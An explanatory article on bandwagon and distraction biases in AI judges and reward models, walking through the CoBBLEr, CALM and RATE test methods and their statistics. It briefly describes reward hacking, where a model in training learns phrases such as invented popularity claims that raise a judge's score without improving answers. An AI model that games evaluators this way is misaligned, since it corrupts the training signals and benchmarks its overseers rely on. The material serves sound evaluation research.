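# How popularity claims and irrelevant content sway AI judges and reward models

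## What AI judges and reward models do, and when a preference is a bias

An AI judge is a model that evaluates answers, usually ones written by another AI model. It reads a question and one or more answers, then picks the better answer or scores an answer. Developers use the verdicts to rank AI systems, sort training data and train new models. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly for questions with many good answers.

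Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared the verdicts of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 by users of a public website. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But a judge that agrees with people on most questions can still switch its verdict on others for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

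### Three kinds of AI judge

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of general text generator behind a chatbot, prompted to evaluate answers. The prompt contains the instructions, the question and the answers, and sometimes a correct solution for comparison. The judge usually writes a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. Some developers also want advice on improving the answer, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists as a separate output. The model reads the whole prompt as one text, so a sentence outside the answers can also affect the verdict.

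A reward model usually starts out as a language model too. Its developers make it output a single number instead of text and train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled to show which one people preferred. Given a question and one answer, it returns a score for how good the answer is, without an explanation. To get a preference between answers, evaluators score each one separately and take the one with the higher score, as *JudgeBench* (2024) does.

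So a reward model normally doesn't see the rival answer, and a sentence such as "most people prefer Answer B" has nothing to refer to. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, left reward models out of their experiments because five of their nine original bias tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. A popularity claim can reach a reward model only as part of the answer itself.

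Typed decision models are the newest kind. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define them as models that take some text and one or more questions, each with a closed list of options, and return a probability for every option without writing any text. The company TypeSafe released a commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) mentions a public leaderboard with about 150 imitations by November.

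Much of this technology is old. Tang and Zheng count reward models among the predecessors of typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities. Their main attraction is their low price. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, the median LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict as the median typed decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it had to write out an explanation.

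### Comparing two answers and scoring one

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and decides which answer is better. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues lets the judge choose A, B or a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes prompts that don't allow ties and prompts that distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones.

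In scoring, the judge rates a single answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10. A typed decision model can also do this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to each level of the scale and returns the probability-weighted average. If the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the model gives the levels probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the score is 3.15, even though 4 is the most probable level.

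Comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 comparisons per question, and that number grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring takes only 20 ratings, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences, and that scores probably drift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. The two methods can also disagree. Li and colleagues point out that an LLM judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. A result about comparisons therefore does not necessarily hold for scores.

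### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which developers compare systems. MT-bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions with follow-ups, and an LLM judge can decide which system handled them better. Newer benchmarks often give the judge a rubric, a list of separate requirements, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that such verdicts now serve as training rewards as well as benchmark results.

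Judges also filter training data. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a collection of about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions, where a judge has to answer three questions about each record before it can be used for training. One pass with a leading LLM judge cost around $1,000 and took about 73 hours of judging time. The stored verdicts had also become unreliable. When two new judges agreed on a session, their verdict matched the stored one only 26.9% of the time. Few people will look at most of these records, so a judge's quirks directly affect the data that the next model learns from.

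A bias can do the most damage during training because it changes the system itself, not just a benchmark's measure of how good the system is. The model in training writes answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a phrase raises the score without improving the answer, the model will tend to use it more. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, name it as a main reason to care about biased judges.

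### An example pair

An AI judge might be asked to choose the more accurate and helpful of two answers to the question "Why is winter colder than summer in Europe?" One answer correctly cites the tilt of the Earth's axis. The other makes the common mistake of saying that the Earth is farther from the Sun in winter, when it is actually closest in early January.

| Version | Better answer | Worse answer |
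|---|---|---|
| Original pair | In winter the northern half of the Earth tilts away from the Sun, so sunlight arrives at a lower angle and for fewer hours a day. | In winter the Earth is farther from the Sun, so less heat reaches us. |
| Popularity claim added | Unchanged | In winter the Earth is farther from the Sun, so less heat reaches us. Most people agree that this is the reason. |
| Off-topic passage added | Unchanged | In winter the Earth is farther from the Sun, so less heat reaches us. The rings of Saturn consist mostly of water ice. |

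The added sentence is the cue, which should not change the verdict. "Most people agree" is a popularity claim, a statement that many people hold a belief or prefer an answer, with no evidence for it. Its effect on a judge is called bandwagon bias. The sentence about Saturn is true and may interest some readers, but it does not help explain winter. When irrelevant content like this changes a verdict, the effect is called distraction bias.

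Either cue can also appear in a note in the judge's prompt, which leaves the wording of both answers unchanged. For popularity, Lukassen and colleagues used notes such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question". Their example of distraction is a note saying that the source of the wrong answer loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce.

### When a preference is a bias

A judge is biased when something irrelevant to the quality being judged changes its verdict. Zhou and colleagues formalize this by letting Q stand for how well each answer does the task, Z for features of the answers that are irrelevant to the task, and C for the context around the answers. The verdict should depend only on Q, so the judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically when Z or C varies and Q stays fixed. In the example, a popularity claim inside the worse answer belongs to Z, and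 a note about what most people prefer belongs to C.

This separates bias from error. A judge that wrongly favours the distance explanation will pick the worse answer in all three rows of the table, but neither cue has changed its choice. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier test collections for mixing the two up, for instance by counting it as bias when a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36. Their measurements suggest the distinction matters in practice. Two reward models each picked the answer people had preferred in about 83% of unaltered pairs. After the researchers introduced cues such as a confident tone or attractive formatting, one model reversed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%.

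A bias can raise a judge's measured accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to answers and found that typed decision models tended to become less likely to choose the answer with the citation. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The rise is as much a sign of bias as the fall, because the judges had not become any better at telling the answers apart.

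A rival definition measures bias against human preference. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) sorts comparisons into groups, such as those where a particular answer is longer, and checks whether the judge's confidence matches how often people chose that answer. If the judge is 80% confident in the longer answer on average but people choose it only 60% of the time, the judge is biased on that group. If people also choose it 80% of the time, the judge is not biased, even if length alone swayed both. This standard is sensible for a judge meant to predict what people will like, but poor for deciding whether "most people agree" changed a verdict about astronomy, since the same sentence may well sway people too.

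*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) counts a judge as faithful if it either ignores irrelevant cues or names the cue that changed its verdict. Naming the cue helps people who read the explanations, but not a training process that uses only the verdict, so an admitted change still counts as bias under the working definition.

### Why the definition needs a stated criterion

Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on which quality the judge is assessing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing informal wording to formal wording. This edit shouldn't change the verdict if the judge has to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, but it may determine the rating if the judge has to rate tone.

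Anecdotes and curious facts work the same way. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the instructions for two rating tasks. Raters judging the relevance of a news summary had to mark down redundant and excess information, so an entertaining aside would lower the score. In the chat task, the top mark for engagingness goes to a reply that is very interesting or presents an interesting fact. The sentence about Saturn might earn that mark in a friendly conversation about the seasons. But the chat task also has a coherence criterion, which gives the lowest mark to a reply that drastically changes the topic, so the same sentence could raise a reply's score for engagingness and lower its score for coherence.

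Many judge prompts are vaguer than the instruction in the winter example, which is narrow enough that an added fact about Saturn should not help. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but gives no order of importance. Under that prompt, creativity could justify rewarding the Saturn sentence and relevance could justify penalising it, so it is hard to call a judge biased for doing either.

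Writing the criterion down is necessary but may not be enough. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports evidence that LLM judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for anyone setting up an LLM judge, including what the judge should evaluate, for which audience, and what the chosen criteria miss. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) concludes that because judges differ in their preferences, users choosing one have to decide which biases are acceptable for their purpose.

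A judge can also be stable without being good. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer on the page would ignore all popularity claims and irrelevant facts. Chen and colleagues therefore require that a verdict change when the relevant quality changes. They tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

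### Other known biases

Popularity claims and irrelevant content are two entries in a longer catalogue, and some of the neighbours are easy to confuse with them.

- Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, usually the first, and it appears when the two answers swap places with no change to their wording.
- Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing; it concerns how much text there is, while distraction bias concerns what the text is about (an off-topic passage also makes an answer longer, so a test has to keep the two apart).
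- Authority bias is undue trust in a citation or an expert's name, so it turns on who supposedly vouches for an answer, where a popularity claim turns on how many people do.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, which is hard to establish because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, that writing may simply be better.

These biases can run in opposite directions in different judges, and they change from one generation of models to the next. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that some judges favoured their own answers while others marked them down. Position bias has shrunk a great deal. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues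 found that a swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five current LLM judges they tested, but up to 24 in 100 for typed decision models. Other recent LLM judges do worse on other material. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

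## Testing a judge by changing one thing

To check whether a verdict is right, someone has to know the right verdict. To check whether an irrelevant sentence changed it, two runs of the same judge are nearly enough. Most tests of bias therefore compare a judge with itself. Researchers change one thing that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes too. For the question about winter, a test of bandwagon bias could go like this:

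1. Fix a pair of answers and settle which one is better, in this case the one about the tilt of the Earth's axis.
2. Send the judge the question and both answers, and record its verdict.
3. Add one cue, such as "Most people agree that this is the reason" at the end of the worse answer, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Send the altered prompt and record the verdict again.
5. Do the same for a few hundred other pairs and count how often the second verdict differs from the first.

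In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) write this in symbols. The original prompt is P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is the instruction, Q the question, and R₁ and R₂ the two answers. The judge's verdict on P is y. An edit g changes one of the answers, say R₂, to g(R₂), or changes I to g(I) if the cue is a note. The verdict on the edited prompt is ŷ, and an unbiased judge gives ŷ = y. The edit must be large enough to expose a bias, but it must keep the answer as correct as before and its meaning as close as possible to the original. Adding a note leaves the answers unchanged, while rewriting an answer can easily alter its correctness or meaning.

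Even when the judge is compared only with itself, researchers need Step 1 to decide where to put the cue and to see whether the changed verdicts got worse. A few wrong labels do little harm, though. Lukassen and colleagues concede that some rejected answers in their preference data may be as good as the chosen ones. Such pairs would distort their accuracy figures but not their count of changed verdicts.

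### CoBBLEr and its chance threshold

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested popularity claims and off-topic remarks along with four other biases. Its benchmark, CoBBLEr, has 50 questions, half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and half that require several steps of reasoning. Sixteen language models, from small open ones to GPT-4, answered the questions and then judged each other's answers. The sixteenth model was added later. The first 15 produced 105 pairs of answers per question, so each judge had 5,250 pairs to compare, and it saw each pair in both orders.

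The researchers labeled the two answers "System Star" and "System Square", gave the judge a reference answer and asked which system's response was more coherent. The judge had to name the better system in a single sentence. For the bandwagon test, the researchers added a made-up statistic after the answers: "85% of people believe that System Star is better." For the distraction test, they added one of four remarks about a system, such as that it plays a lot of soccer and basketball or can do a 60-second handstand.

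The paper's two versions describe the scoring differently. In the first, Koo and colleagues prompted the judge twice for each pair, so that the note named each answer once, and gave 25% as the score for a judge that chooses at random. That figure makes sense if a pair counts as biased only when the judge follows the note both times, since the probability of doing so by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The later version no longer mentions the two prompts and treats any choice of the named answer as a sign of influence, which would put chance at 50%. The study's human experiment supports the stricter reading. Paid workers recruited online made 30 comparisons from 15 pairs, with the note moved from one answer to the other, and the researchers divided the number of biased pairs by 15.

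### What an agreement count leaves out

CoBBLEr's score records agreement with the named answer. It does not involve the verdict that the judge would have given without the note, so it can't show whether the note changed anything. Suppose a judge prefers System Star's answer when there is no note:

| How the judge treats the note | Choice when the note names Star | Choice when the note names Square | Counts as biased | Verdicts changed by the note |
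|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Star | Star | No | 0 of 2 |
| Follows it | Star | Square | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Avoids the named answer | Square | Star | No | 1 of 2 |

A judge that ignores all notes scores 0, but so does a judge that always avoids the answer a note names, even though the notes determine all of its verdicts. GPT-4 scored 0 on both the bandwagon and the distraction test. This is good evidence that it did not follow the notes, but it does not show that it was neutral, because it may have leaned away from the answers they named.

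A score of 0 can also mean that the model rarely gave a verdict. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0 on the bandwagon test too, but Koo and colleagues got a usable verdict from it on only 3% of those prompts. They say their findings apply only to models that produced valid verdicts, so LLaMA's 0 should not count as a success.

The 25% threshold has a similar problem. Koo and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to score about 25%, but that is what a judge would score by tossing a coin. An unbiased judge with firm views on every pair would score 0. A judge that let the note decide one pair in five and ignored it on the rest would score 20%, which is still below the threshold.

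High scores are easier to interpret, because a judge that follows the note both times has given opposite verdicts on the same two answers when only the note changed. It may still be unclear which part of the note mattered. Koo and colleagues checked this for eight of the judges by changing the statistic to 0%. ChatGPT's score fell from 86% to 0, as expected if it was reacting to the claimed majority. The score of Vicuna, a small open model, only fell from 81% to 79%, so it probably followed any note in favor of an answer, largely regardless of the number.

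### CALM: a verdict before and after

Ye and colleagues fixed the main weakness by recording a verdict without the cue as well. Their benchmark, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), covers twelve biases and creates the cues in several ways:

- Notes carry the popularity claims, the off-topic remarks and statements about the identity of an answer's author.
- Another language model rewrites an answer to make it longer, give it an emotional tone or break its reasoning, and it invents citations to append.
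- For position bias the answers swap places, and for a bias towards famous names the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" become the names of AI models.
- The other three tests concern the judge's own behavior: whether it does better after reasoning step by step, whether it overrates its own answers, and whether it scores an answer differently when it knows that the answer is a revised version.

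The pairs come from three collections. The fact-related set has 500 mathematics and science questions with definite answers. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct and complete answers to each, one less clear and coherent than the other. For example, the worse answer to a question about the price of a pen reaches the correct $1 but includes the words "boom" and "dude". The alignment set has 439 questions, from coding to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from public preference data. CALM uses 150 of these pairs to test the effect of popularity claims and all 439 to test the effect of off-topic remarks. It uses the third set, which has 500 questions, only for the test with revised answers.

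The choice of answer pairs affects the results. Ye and colleagues found larger effects on the alignment set and suggest that its answers are often close in quality, so a small influence can change the verdict. Differences in quality are more obvious in the fact-related set. Suppose a popularity claim changes a judge's verdicts on the preference data, but a longer answer doesn't change them on the mathematics questions. This doesn't necessarily show that the judge is more sensitive to popularity than to length, because the two tests use different questions.

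### Subtracting chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts if it gets the same prompt twice. The six judges in CALM ran at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the original prompt twice and defined two rates. For n altered prompts, let yᵢ be the first verdict on original prompt i, yᵢ′ the second verdict on that prompt, and ŷᵢ the verdict with the cue.

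- Robustness rate: RR = (number of prompts with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / n
- Consistency rate: CR = (number of prompts with yᵢ′ = yᵢ) / n

CALM reports both rates, but its main measure is the robustness rate, which can overstate bias on its own. When Ye and colleagues replaced the labels of the answers with the names of AI models, GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.858, meaning that about 14% of its verdicts changed. Its consistency rate on the same data was 0.856, so the names changed no more verdicts than sending the prompt again did.

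Lukassen and colleagues subtract one rate from the other and call the result the excess:

- Excess: E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts. When the cue is added, 200 of them change, so the robustness rate is 0.80. When the judge gets the original prompts again, 80 change, so the consistency rate is 0.92. The excess is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, so adding the cue changed about 12 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the original prompts did.

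The true effect is probably a little larger, because when only two verdicts are possible, chance can flip a verdict back after the cue has changed it, which hides the change. Lukassen and colleagues show that if the cue changes a share q of verdicts and chance acts independently of it, then E = q × (2CR − 1). In the example, q = 0.12 / 0.84, or about 0.143. The cue flips 143 verdicts, and chance flips about 11 of those back and about 69 of the other 857. That leaves 132 + 69 = 201 changes, which matches the observed 200 apart from rounding.

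They still report the plain difference because the correction assumes that the cue and chance flip verdicts independently, which is doubtful. Both tend to flip close calls, so they probably flip the same pairs more often than independence would imply. This overlap would put the difference further below the true effect, but the difference never exceeds the true effect as long as chance flips verdicts equally often with and without the cue. The correction would hardly matter for judges that almost always repeat their verdicts. For the least consistent judges in their study, the difference is about 18% too low.

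Their October 2026 study applied nine of CALM's twelve tests to eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges. They left out the three tests that concern the judge's own reasoning or answers, since a typed decision model writes neither, and added three others, described below. Each judge got 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. The altered prompts included popularity notes claiming majorities of 60, 70, 80 and 90%.

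The median typed decision model beat the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests on the robustness rate alone, but in only three on the excess, which subtracts chance. Most typed decision models almost never change a verdict on a repeated prompt, and this raises their robustness rate in every test, whatever the cue.

### How large an excess counts as a bias

A small excess can arise by luck. To check for this, Lukassen and colleagues use a permutation test. Suppose a judge gives a first verdict on a pair and then five more, one on the original prompt repeated and four with different popularity notes added. If the notes have no effect, all five later verdicts are effectively on the same prompt, and any of them could have been the repetition. The researchers therefore pick one of the five at random to treat as the repetition, do the same for every other pair, and recalculate the excess.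 They repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of these shuffles in which the excess is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

For example, suppose the judge chose A at first, chose A again on the repeated prompt, and chose B under all four notes. Before averaging over pairs, this pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the real excess. In four of the five possible shuffles, a B is treated as the verdict on the repeated prompt. Only one of the other four verdicts then matches the first, so the contribution is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The average over all five shuffles is exactly 0, as it should be for a cue with no effect. If many pairs look like this one, the real excess will be far larger than almost any shuffled one.

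The researchers also adjust the p-values for the number of tests, because some of the many combinations of judge and cue would otherwise look significant by chance.

Statistical significance was very easy to reach. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 showed a significant excess. A model that always repeats its verdicts has so little noise that even a handful of changes is significant. Lukassen and colleagues therefore speak of a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 0.05. An excess of 0.05 means that the cue changes 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. They calculate the interval by redrawing the pairs at random 10,000 times and seeing how much the excess varies. Only 43 of the 88 combinations meet this criterion.

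Three of their results show how the rule works:

| Judge and change | Excess per 100 verdicts | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, answers swapped | 8 | 6 to 11 | Bias |
| Solar Decide, names of AI models added | 8 | 4 to 12 | Unclear |
| Perplexity Decider, neutral note added | 2 | 1 to 3 | No bias, though significant |

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is a judgment call. The median typed decision model counts as biased in 8.5 of the twelve tests with a margin of 0.02, and in 4 with a margin of 0.10. So saying "this judge has five biases" means little without giving the margin, and the excess itself is more informative.

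The rule also favors noisy judges. Solar Decide has three biases, the fewest of the eight typed decision models, but it changes about one verdict in ten when an alignment prompt is simply repeated. This noise widens its intervals, and seven of its tests remain unclear. A developer who chose it for its few biases would get a judge with partly random verdicts and biases that are hard to measure.

### Putting the cue on each answer in turn

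A cue can raise or lower the score a judge gives an answer, and the direction is often hard to predict. An invented citation, for example, might make an answer look well supported or suspicious. If the test adds the citation only to the worse answer, a judge that penalizes citations will seem to improve, and the test will miss the harm this bias does elsewhere.

CALM put the extra length on the worse answer, and its published examples do the same with citations and claimed majorities. Lukassen and colleagues added tests with the citation and the padding on the better answer. The results for citations, partly mentioned above, show why this was necessary:

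| Judge | Accuracy without a citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Median LLM judge of 2026 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, favors answers with citations, while the newer judges favor answers without them and react more strongly. A test that added a citation only to the worse answer would make GPT-3.5 Turbo look like the only biased judge, and one that added it only to the better answer would make it look like the only unbiased one. Avoiding an invented source may be sensible, and only a test with real citations could show whether the newer judges avoid those too. But the verdict still should not depend on which answer has the citation.

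Which answer gets the citation also limits how many verdicts can change. If a judge disfavors answers with citations, adding one to the worse answer can flip only the verdicts that favored that answer, which were about a third of the total for the median typed decision model. Adding it to the better answer can flip the other two thirds.

When a judge is nearly always right to begin with, the result depends heavily on which answer is changed. On the pairs that CALM uses for emotional tone, the median typed decision model picked the better answer 99% of the time. Rewriting the worse answer in an emotional tone changed almost nothing, because there were hardly any wrong verdicts to correct. Rewriting the better answer that way cut accuracy to 42%. Some of that drop may come from lost clarity rather than tone, but a test that changed only the worse answer would have made the model look almost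 perfectly robust.

CoBBLEr's notes named each answer in turn, and so did CALM's off-topic notes. Lukassen and colleagues made an exception for popularity notes, which always named the worse answer. They argue that a claimed majority can only sway a judge toward the answer it names, so it can do harm only when that answer is the worse one. This assumes that no judge reacts against popularity claims. A judge that did would look more accurate in their test, as the newer judges did when citations were added to the worse answer. The assumption seems to have held for the judges they tested, because none of them chose the named answer less often overall after the note.

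### A control for the note itself

Adding any sentence to a prompt might change a few verdicts, whatever its content. To measure this effect, Lukassen and colleagues added a control note that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. They compared it with CALM's identity notes, which describe an assistant as, for instance, a refugee or a woman. For the median typed decision model, the identity notes had an excess of 3 in 100 and the software engineer note had 4. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the stated identity mattered, though without the control the 3 might have looked like a small prejudice for or against these groups.

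The same comparison is useful for popularity claims and off-topic remarks. If a note about pasta changes 4 verdicts in 100 and a note about software engineering also changes 4, the judge is slightly sensitive to extra text, and there is no reason to think the topic of pasta has a special effect.

### The order of the answers

The order of the answers can distort a test even when the cue has nothing to do with order. In the data that CALM released, the better answer always comes first, and Ye and colleagues do not report shuffling the answers before showing them to the judges. If they did not shuffle them, a judge that favors the first answer would look accurate. It might also look robust, since a note in favor of the worse answer would have to overcome both the better answer's quality and its position. A judge that favors the second answer would look less accurate, and possibly more easily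 swayed, than it is.

In Lukassen and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly favored the first answer, and swapping the two answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The researchers therefore showed the better answer first in only half of the pairs. Telling the judge to ignore the order is no substitute for balancing the order. They gave every judge CALM's instruction, which includes an explicit request to ignore the order, and all eight typed decision models still had a position bias.

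Ties can reintroduce the same problem, because three of the typed decision models always return the first option when both have a probability of 50%. Counting these ties as verdicts would falsely show a bias toward the first option, so Lukassen and colleagues leave them out. For the model Tev1, this affected 414 of 15,195 requests. They also found that most of the citations in CALM's released file seemed to belong to other questions, and generated new ones.

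Such details may change the results considerably. Both studies tested GPT-4o with off-topic notes on the same 439 pairs. The excess was 0.925 − 0.790 = 0.135 in CALM but 0.05 in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, who shuffled the answers and set the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7. Either change might explain the gap, and nobody has tested them separately. Until someone does, it is risky to compare a new judge's robustness with CALM's 2024 figures. Running the old and new judges on the same prompts, as Lukassen and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

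## When a rewrite changes more than it should

Unlike a note, a rewrite that is meant to change one property of an answer often changes others as well. For example, researchers might ask a language model to add an interesting aside to the wrong answer about winter:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | In winter the Earth is farther from the Sun, so less heat reaches us. |
| Rewrite | In winter the Earth is farther from the Sun, whose light, fascinatingly, takes about eight minutes to get here, so much less heat reaches us. |

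The rewrite includes the aside, but it is also 11 words longer, separates the cause from its supposed effect, and turns "less heat" into "much less heat", which makes the false claim stronger. If a judge rates the rewrite lower than the original, any of these changes could be the reason.

Real rewrites have the same problem. *VoirDire* (2026) uses an older set of GPT-4 rewrites that were meant to add attractive formatting or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. Changes in accuracy are harder to spot. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice edits that alter a claim, such as replacing "often" with "always". The judges wrongly approved such edits more often when the rest of the passage had changed too. The increase ranged from 23 percentage points for GLM to 60 for DeepSeek. So without further help, an AI judge is a poor check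 on whether a rewrite kept the meaning. With a checklist, three of the four judges wrongly approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

### Comparing answers that already differ

Researchers could avoid rewriting altogether. They could collect existing answers, sort them into those with an aside and those without, and compare the average scores that a reward model gives to the two groups. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method:

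- Naive estimate = average score of answers with the property − average score of answers without it

This measures a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Perhaps the people who add asides are also better writers. Their answers would then score higher even if asides had no effect on the reward model's scores. Collecting more such answers wouldn't help, because the asides would still come with better writing. The researchers could compare only answers of similar writing quality, but they would also have to think of every other difference between the groups and measure it.

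### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues want to know how much the score would change if the property changed and everything else stayed the same. For a question X, let Y(1) be an answer with the property and Y(0) the same answer without it, and let R be the reward model's score. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

- ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

E is the average over all questions and answers. One can also average the effect over only the answers that have the property, or only those that lack it. These averages may differ, since adding asides to plain answers may not have the same effect as removing them from chatty ones.

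The difficulty is that each answer exists in only one of the two versions, and a language model has to write the other. If it also corrects spelling mistakes along the way, the score will reflect the corrections as well as the property. RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with this by rewriting the answer a second time:

1. Take an answer without the property and have a language model add it, with an instruction to change nothing else.
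2. Have the model remove the property from the rewritten answer, with the same instruction.
3. Subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first. Ignore the score of the original.
4. For answers that have the property to begin with, remove it first and then put it back. Subtract the score of the version without the property from the score of the version with it.
5. Average all the differences.

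Both texts in each comparison have now passed through the rewriting model. If it always corrects spelling, neither has spelling mistakes, and the corrections no longer affect the difference.

The algebra is short. Assume that the score is the sum of two parts, T and O. T depends on the property and on features that rewriting never changes, such as the language of the answer. O depends on features that rewriting might change by accident. Call these features u in the original, u₁ after the first rewrite and u₂ after the second. For an answer that starts without the property:

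- One rewrite: [T(1) + O(u₁)] − [T(0) + O(u)] = [T(1) − T(0)] + [O(u₁) − O(u)]
- Two rewrites: [T(1) + O(u₁)] − [T(0) + O(u₂)] = [T(1) − T(0)] + [O(u₁) − O(u₂)]

T(1) − T(0) is the effect of the property, and the second bracket on each line is the error. With one rewrite, the error is the value of all the accidental changes. With two, the error averages out to zero if accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, because u₁ and u₂ then follow the same distribution. Individual answers can still have errors, but the average error shrinks as the number of answers grows.

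The proof assumes that accidental changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the property, and that their effect on the score adds to the property's own effect. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, and leave open whether weaker ones would be enough.

### An example with invented scores

Imagine a reward model that takes off 0.5 points for an aside and adds 1.5 points for tidy wording. The collection has two answers. Answer 1 is clumsy and has no aside, and Answer 2 is tidy and has one. The rewriting model always tidies the wording. All scores here are invented:

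| Answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 (clumsy, no aside) | 6.0 (tidy, aside added) | 6.5 (tidy, aside removed) |
| 2 | 6.0 (tidy, aside) | 6.5 (tidy, aside removed) | 6.0 (tidy, aside restored) |

The three methods give different results:

- The naive method gives 6.0 − 5.0 = +1.0, so the reward model seems to love asides.
- With one rewrite, Answer 1 gives 6.0 − 5.0 = +1.0 and Answer 2 gives 6.0 − 6.5 = −0.5. The average is +0.25, which is closer but still has the wrong sign.
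- With two rewrites, both answers give 6.0 − 6.5 = −0.5, the true effect.

A single rewrite would have done better if both originals had been equally clumsy. Tidying makes the aside look too good when the original lacks one and too bad when the original has one, so the two errors would have cancelled. They don't cancel here because clumsiness and asides are correlated in the collection, which is also why the naive method fails.

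### Tests where the right answer is known

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on properties that should not affect a reward model's score, such as whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the reviews. One of these reviews originally began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and received a score of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the beginning to "Great to see" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It was" but kept the correct spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seems to lower this review's score by 2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but makes no difference when the two rewrites are compared.

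The averages show the same pattern. As the researchers added more spelling mistakes, the naive and single-rewrite methods increasingly made an initial vowel look harmful, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

A second experiment measured the effect of length on a model that only decides whether a film review is positive. The researchers started with about 9,000 reviews, in which half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long. They changed the mix step by step until all positive reviews were long and all negative ones were short. The naive estimate followed this artificial correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

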